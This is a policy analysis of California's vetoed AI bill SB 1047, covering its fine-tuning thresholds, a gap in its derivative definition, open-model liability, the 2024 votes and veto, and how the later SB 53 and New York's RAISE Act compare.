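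Another difficulty arose when several companies fine-tuned the same open model in turn, because a company might not know how much fine-tuning the model had received before downloading it. Calvin explained that, under the August amendments, a person became a developer only if they alone did enough fine-tuning to meet the threshold. He and Mowshowitz both expected courts to recognize when companies had split a run between them to avoid the rule.

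But companies could also pass the threshold together without planning to. If one company fine-tunes the illustrative model with 2 × 10^25 operations and publishes the result, and an unrelated company adds another 2 × 10^25, the final model has received 4 × 10^25 operations of fine-tuning at a cost of about $53 million. That arguably makes it a new covered model, but neither company did enough of the fine-tuning to be its developer.

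### A gap in the definition of a derivative

Every modified copy of a covered model had to be either a new covered model or a derivative so that someone would be responsible for it, and under the July text every copy was one or the other. According to Foley & Lardner's summary of that text, a fine-tuned copy was a derivative if the fine-tuning used less than 3 × 10^25 operations, regardless of its cost.

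In August the drafters added the $10 million condition to both definitions. The enrolled text, like the 22 August version, defined a fine-tuned derivative as a copy fine-tuned with no more than 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost of more than $10 million. The $4 million fine-tune did not meet that definition and was too small to be a new covered model. Read literally, the bill made the original developer responsible for a $13 million fine-tune as a derivative but not for a $4 million one.

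This was almost certainly a mistake. To match the new test for covered models, the definition should have included any fine-tuned copy that failed either the compute or the dollar test.

The gap would have grown as computing power became cheaper. If 3 × 10^25 operations cost $10 million or less, no fine-tune could cost more than $10 million without exceeding that number of operations. On Mowshowitz's forecast, the category of fine-tuned derivatives would have been empty by January 2027 unless the agency raised the compute threshold.

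None of the lawyers and supporters who explained the definition pointed out the problem. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Legislature Passes Bills Regulating AI* (2024) repeated the faulty wording. Inside Global Tech, a legal blog, said that a fine-tuned derivative needed at least 3 × 10^25 operations, which reversed the compute test. The sponsors' summary described a derivative simply as a copy or modified version of a covered model, and Mowshowitz wrote that the original developer remained responsible for small fine-tunes. Both were probably right about the intention, but the definition's wording did not achieve it.

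### What the gap did to the original developer's duties

A developer could have tried to use the gap to exempt its own products. Companies usually fine-tune a model before release so that it follows instructions and refuses dangerous requests. If the illustrative company had spent $4 million on this fine-tuning, it could have argued that the finished product was neither a covered model nor a derivative, and that the ban on releasing dangerous models did not apply.

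A court would very probably have rejected that argument. The state could have answered that this work was part of training the covered model and that any other reading would have let every developer escape the bill. The bill's rule of liberal construction would also have favored the state.

Fine-tuning by outsiders was a harder case, but several provisions would have reduced the gap in coverage. The definition of a derivative separately included copies combined with other software and copies with modifications unrelated to fine-tuning. A $4 million fine-tune might have counted as a derivative if it was built into an application or given access to new tools, but its weights alone, posted on a public website, would not have.

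Some of the original developer's duties did not depend on whether a modified copy counted as a "derivative". The protocol had to describe how the developer's tests assessed the risks of "post-training modifications", a term that included fine-tuning at any cost. The developer also had to take reasonable care to prevent the covered model itself from materially enabling a critical harm. If someone cheaply fine-tuned the published weights to help users build weapons, the Attorney General could have based a case on the original model, regardless of the modified copy's status.

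The gap would have mattered more for duties specific to derivatives, such as taking reasonable care to make their actions traceable. Defendants could also have cited it to argue that the Legislature had deliberately excluded cheap fine-tunes. Calvin's promise about smaller runs concerned the obligations of the person doing the fine-tuning, not those of the original developer, though it might have seemed to support this argument.

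### The dispute over open models

Supporters of open models objected that a developer cannot control what others do with published weights. A critic quoted in THE Journal's *California AI Regulation Bill Moves to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024) said the bill seemed intended to "freeze open source AI development at the 2024 level". The critic acknowledged that no open model had yet reached 10^26 operations, but expected that open models could reach it.

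Much of this criticism was out of date because it relied on the benchmark test and the broad shutdown duty that Wiener had removed in June. Representative Zoe Lofgren raised a more current concern that the bill might make the original developer liable for downstream uses of an open model, according to Davis Wright Tremaine.

The $10 million floor protected people who fine-tuned open models, but her concern was for the companies that published them. Once the dollar test began to matter, the floor would even have worked against those companies, since they were meant to remain responsible for fine-tunes that cost less than $10 million.

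The sponsors' better answer was a causation clause. Under the enrolled text, a harm counted as a "critical harm" only if the developer had "caused or materially enabled" it by creating, storing, using or releasing the model or a derivative. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* predicted that judges would ask whether the developer's act was a "but-for cause", meaning the harm would not have happened without it.

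Suppose a criminal spends $5,000 on fine-tuning to remove the safeguards from the illustrative company's published model, then uses it to make a biological weapon. The company would not have materially enabled the harm if an older model or a textbook would have helped just as much, but it probably would have if no other available tool could have provided the help. Even then, Mowshowitz stressed, the company would have been liable only if it had also failed to take reasonable care.

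This answered the claim that any harmful fine-tune would make the original developer liable, but it left unclear what reasonable care required of a company whose safeguards someone else could remove for $5,000. The company could fine-tune the model itself before release to see what dangerous abilities emerged, or keep the most hazardous material out of its training data. If neither was enough, reasonable care might have meant not publishing the weights.

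Mowshowitz accepted that outcome, arguing that a company unable to release a model without negligence should fix the problem or change its business model. Opponents could fairly reply that the bill would have prevented some open releases, and that a company unsure of its tests might also have withheld a safe model. The two sides disagreed about how often this would happen, which nobody could measure in 2024, when no open model was large enough for the bill to cover.

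The causation clause also favored companies that published later. The first company to release weights with a dangerous new ability could not have pointed to an equally capable alternative, but its competitors could have pointed to that company's model. If two such models were already available, each developer could have argued that the criminal would have used the other one. California courts often deal with this problem by asking whether each defendant's conduct was a substantial factor in the harm, and they might have read "materially enabled" the same way.

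## The final votes, the veto and the laws that followed, 2024 to 2026

The Assembly passed SB 1047 on 28 August 2024, the Senate accepted the Assembly's changes the next day, and Governor Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. Anthropic had given the August amendments qualified approval, but most opponents still opposed the bill. None of Newsom's published reasons for the veto concerned the four duties that Wiener had eased in August. California's next law on the subject, SB 53, has no duty of reasonable care, but it allows penalties before any harm occurs.

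### The floor amendments of 22 August

The last amendments, which the Assembly adopted on 22 August, did not greatly change developers' duties. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, which the sponsors prepared around 19 August, already listed reasonable care, the limit on penalties, the $10 million fine-tuning test and the removal of criminal penalties.

The summary differs from the 22 August print, as LegiPlex reproduces it, on two duties. Under the summary, developers had to re-evaluate their safeguards "periodically", while the print required this every year. The summary also listed a duty, which Wiener had added in April, to take any other "reasonably necessary" measures before release. The print kept only a similar duty that applied before training. If both differences date from 22 August, that day's amendments gave developers a fixed deadline for re-evaluation and removed a vague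 obligation before release. The ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk still applied.

The differences may also come from loose drafting. The summary described the Attorney General as suing once he "finds" a violation, wording that the Judiciary Committee had removed in July. The summary was therefore probably based partly on older descriptions of the bill.

The duties did not change after 22 August. That day's version of the bill already limited the shutdown duty to covered models "controlled by a developer". One of the few later edits replaced "operable" with "operative" in the digest's description of CalCompute.

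### Reactions to the amended bill

Anthropic changed its position the most. In July it offered to support the bill only if the Legislature amended it. On 21 August its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Newsom that the bill was "substantially improved" and that its "benefits likely outweigh its costs", as quoted in TechYes' *California sb 1047 ai safety bill passed state assembly governor newsom signature*. Amodei added that Anthropic was not certain of this assessment, and he did not ask Newsom to sign the bill.

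OpenAI opposed the bill despite the amendments. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to Wiener the same week, arguing mainly that the federal government should regulate frontier models. That objection applied to any California law on the subject, so no change to perjury, penalties or the standard of care could have met it. Google and Meta also remained opposed. Elon Musk, whose company xAI trains large models, announced his support on 26 August, but he attributed it to his long-standing view that governments should regulate AI, not to the amendments.

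The best-known statements from Congress came before the amended text existed. On 15 August, the day the Appropriations Committee released the bill, eight California Democrats in the House of Representatives, including Zoe Lofgren, sent Newsom a letter asking him to veto it. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker, called the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed" the next day.

### The votes

The Assembly vote was 48–16, with 16 of the 80 members not voting. The bill needed 41 votes, so it passed with seven to spare. The Senate concurred by 30–9, where 21 votes would have been enough. (An early entry on LegiScan's *Comments* page gave the Senate vote as 29–9, which explains why some accounts differ.)

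The Senate passed the bill 32–1 in May and 30–9 in August, although the August version was easier on developers, with narrower perjury provisions and later penalties. These changes are unlikely to have caused the loss of support. Most of the public campaign against the bill came after the May vote, and senators who had paid little attention to it in the spring were now hearing from investors, companies and members of Congress. The removal of the exemption in June had also given developers a new reason to object. The amendments may still have kept some wavering members from voting no, particularly in the Assembly, where the margin was smaller.

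The Legislature can override a veto with two-thirds of each house, or 54 votes in the Assembly and 27 in the Senate. SB 1047 had received enough votes in the Senate but was six short in the Assembly. The Legislature had not overridden a veto in more than four decades, and it did not try to override this one.

### Newsom's reasons

In his veto message, Newsom objected mainly to the bill's scope. He wrote that covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous.

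The June amendments had made this part of the bill more dependent on size by deleting the performance test and adding the $100 million floor, and the August amendments did not change it. But keeping the performance test would not have satisfied Newsom, because a small model built for biology could be dangerous without matching a large general model on common benchmarks.

His second objection was that the bill's standards did not depend on how people used a model. He wrote that the bill applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model, whether or not anyone had deployed it in a high-risk setting. This was the closest he came to discussing a duty that the Legislature had amended, because the June amendments had removed the limited duty exemption and left even harmless large models subject to the full list of duties.

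Newsom's third reason was that regulation should be based on evidence and keep pace with the technology. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a July 2025 hearing, quotes his refusal to accept a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) partly provided for changes in the technology, since the Government Operations Agency would have updated the compute thresholds every year from 2027. But the agency could have changed only how large a model had to be for the bill to cover it, so it could not have added a small model because of its capabilities.

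Newsom did not mention perjury, the Attorney General's suits, reasonable care or the fine-tuning threshold. He agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe", and wrote that "severe consequences for bad actors must be clear and enforceable". Six weeks earlier, Wiener had agreed to limit the main civil penalty to violations that caused harm or an imminent risk. That change moved the bill further from the severe consequences Newsom said he wanted.

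The August changes may still have influenced Newsom. He had no reason to object to a perjury clause that Wiener had already removed, and governors do not have to publish all their reasons. But his veto message does show that the amendments answered critics whose objections differed from his. Newsom also did not adopt OpenAI's argument for leaving the matter to the federal government. He wrote that California might well have to act alone if Congress did not act.

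### SB 53 kept a scope based on size

After the veto, Newsom convened the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, which published its final report in June 2025. Wiener used the report's recommendations for SB 53, which passed the Senate 37–0 in its first vote there. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) has the same compute threshold as SB 1047 but no test based on training cost. A "frontier developer" is someone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. Most duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", which must also have had annual revenue above $500 million, counting its affiliates.

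Newsom signed SB 53 even though it has much the same limitation he had criticized in SB 1047, since it does not cover small, specialized models either. The Legislature acknowledged in the bill's opening findings that such models may one day need further legislation. SB 53 is also harder to update than SB 1047 would have been, because the Department of Technology can only recommend new definitions to the Legislature. The most likely reason Newsom signed this bill after vetoing the earlier one is that SB 53 requires much less of the companies it covers. It mainly requires disclosure, which makes its narrow scope easier to accept.

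The table compares the two California texts on the points that Wiener amended in August 2024.

| Subject | SB 1047 as passed | SB 53 as signed |
|---|---|---|
| Signed statements | Statement of compliance on release and every year, signed by the chief technology officer or a more senior officer | None |
| False statements | Banned where they also broke another state law; no separate penalty for developers | Banned if materially false or misleading, unless made in good faith and reasonable |
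| Civil penalty before harm | Only for an imminent risk or threat to public safety | For any listed violation by a large frontier developer |
| Maximum for the illustrative company | $20 million, then $60 million for each later violation | $1 million for each violation |
| Standard of care | Reasonable care, and a ban on release at an unreasonable risk | No such duty; "due care" appears only in the findings |
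| Fine-tuning | A new covered model from 3 × 10^25 operations costing more than $10 million | Counts toward the 10^26 threshold; no separate threshold |

### False statements and penalties without harm

SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage that risk. Large frontier developers also may not make such statements about whether they follow their own "frontier AI framework", the act's name for a published safety plan. The act does not require any officer to certify compliance.

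The exception for honest statements was a late addition. It was one of several changes the Legislature made to narrow the bill and address opponents' concerns, according to a second committee analysis of *SB 53* (2025), from September. The exception applies only if the company made the statement in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances, so a company that honestly but carelessly claims to have secured its model can still violate the act. SB 53 thus covers more false statements than SB 1047's perjury clause did, but the penalty is a fine for the company rather than a felony conviction for the person who signed.

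SB 53's penalties also do not depend on harm. The Attorney General can seek a penalty when a large frontier developer fails to publish or send a required document, makes a prohibited statement, fails to report a safety incident or does not follow its own framework. Anthropic, which supported SB 53, had accepted similar early enforcement in its July 2024 letter.

In the earlier example, a team skips a required test. Suppose the company also has enough revenue to be a large frontier developer, its framework promises the test, and its website claims that it followed the framework. Under SB 1047, the July text would have allowed a civil penalty of up to $20 million, while the final text would have allowed none without harm or an imminent risk. Under SB 53, the company could owe up to $2 million, $1 million for breaking its framework and another $1 million for the false claim.

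These penalties are small for the companies concerned. The Legislature cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million in September 2025. For a company that barely meets the revenue test, $1 million is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue. If a precaution costs $3 million and skipping it counts as a single violation, the company saves money by skipping it even if it is certain to pay the maximum. Concern for its reputation and the risk of ordinary lawsuits would have to provide the rest of the incentive to take the precaution.

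Detection is also less likely than it would have been under SB 1047, which called for annual outside audits from 2026. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required audits from 2030, but the Legislature dropped that requirement and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. The act's own protections mainly cover employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of serious incidents.

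Frontier developers with lower revenue face no civil penalty under the act. They must report incidents and may not make false statements, but the penalty clause covers only large frontier developers. SB 1047 would have imposed its full set of duties on a startup that spent $200 million on training and had $50 million in revenue.

SB 53 does not mention injunctions against developers, except in whistleblower cases. It preserves remedies under other laws, so the Attorney General could probably use California's unfair competition law to seek a court order requiring a developer to supply a missing framework. Stopping the release of a dangerous model would be much harder, because the act does not prohibit it.

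### "Due care" without a duty

SB 53 mentions care only in its opening findings, where the Legislature writes that safety will depend in part on developers "taking due care" in proportion to the foreseeable risks. Findings can help a court interpret a statute, but they do not create a duty that the Attorney General can enforce.

A large frontier developer must describe how it approaches ten subjects, including tests for dangerous capabilities, safeguards, cybersecurity and the use of outside evaluators, and must then do what it has described. These duties take the place of a standard of care. According to the committee's July analysis, the bill set no particular standards for these plans and only required developers to explain "whether and how" they managed catastrophic risks.

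This changes the outcome for a company whose tests are good but leave some doubts unresolved. Suppose again that outside experts split evenly on whether the illustrative company's model would help a novice build a biological weapon. SB 1047's ban on unreasonable risks might have stopped the release, but SB 53 lets the company go ahead if its framework allows it. The company must publish a summary of the assessment and its results, so outsiders would have some chance to see the disagreement.

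The arrangement encourages companies to promise little in their frameworks, because they then have little to violate. A company that promises demanding tests takes on a legal risk that its competitors avoid. Public criticism may push companies to promise more, since they have to publish their frameworks and explain material changes within 30 days.

Ordinary negligence law still applies, because SB 53 does not relieve anyone of duties under other laws. A person injured after a release could cite a company's framework as evidence of which dangers the company knew about. But unlike SB 1047, SB 53 does not give courts a list of factors for judging care or let the Attorney General sue for damages on behalf of those harmed.

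### Fine-tuning without a dollar test

SB 53 adds together the operations used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or other material modification. A developer that trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and then spends 3 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning has used 1.1 × 10^26, so the result is a frontier model. Under SB 1047, the developer could have argued that only the first stage counted as training, and so the model was not a covered model.

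The rule is more lenient for companies that fine-tune someone else's model. A person is a frontier developer only if they have used, or intend to use, enough computing power to meet the threshold. The company behind the $53 million fine-tune would have been a developer under SB 1047. On the most natural reading of SB 53, it has no duties, because someone else did the original training. At the illustrative price, it would have to spend more than $133 million on fine-tuning to become a frontier developer.

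The original developer's position is less clear because SB 53 has no category for derivatives. This avoids the drafting gap that left cheap fine-tunes outside SB 1047's definition, but the act also has no express duty to guard against what others do with a model. Its definition of "deploy" does include making a model available for modification, and its definition of catastrophic risk includes a risk to which deployment would materially contribute. A large frontier developer that publishes its weights should therefore consider dangerous fine-tunes when it assesses the release, although the act does not require its safeguards to work against them.

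Under SB 1047's cost floors, falling prices could have taken a model out of the bill's scope. SB 53 has no cost floor, but dangerous models could still fall outside its scope if developers learn to build them with fewer than 10^26 operations.

### New York's RAISE Act and the federal challenge

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was narrowed in a similar way. The version the Legislature passed in June 2025 banned developers from deploying a frontier model if this would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, much as SB 1047 had. It allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

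Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amendments that dropped the ban on releasing models that are too dangerous and brought the text close to SB 53. According to Hochul, the state's Attorney General can sue large developers for failing to file required reports or for making false statements. The maximum penalties fell to $1 million and $3 million. As in California, the state can sue before any harm occurs.

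SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and the RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. California's first official summaries of safety incidents and whistleblower reports are not due until 2027, so as of late 2026 the state has not yet published the main evidence outsiders could use to judge how well its law is working.

The federal government may try to limit both laws. In December 2025 President Donald Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so the outcome depends on the courts or on Congress. SB 53 does not apply where it conflicts with federal law, and if a court strikes down one of its provisions, the rest can remain in force.
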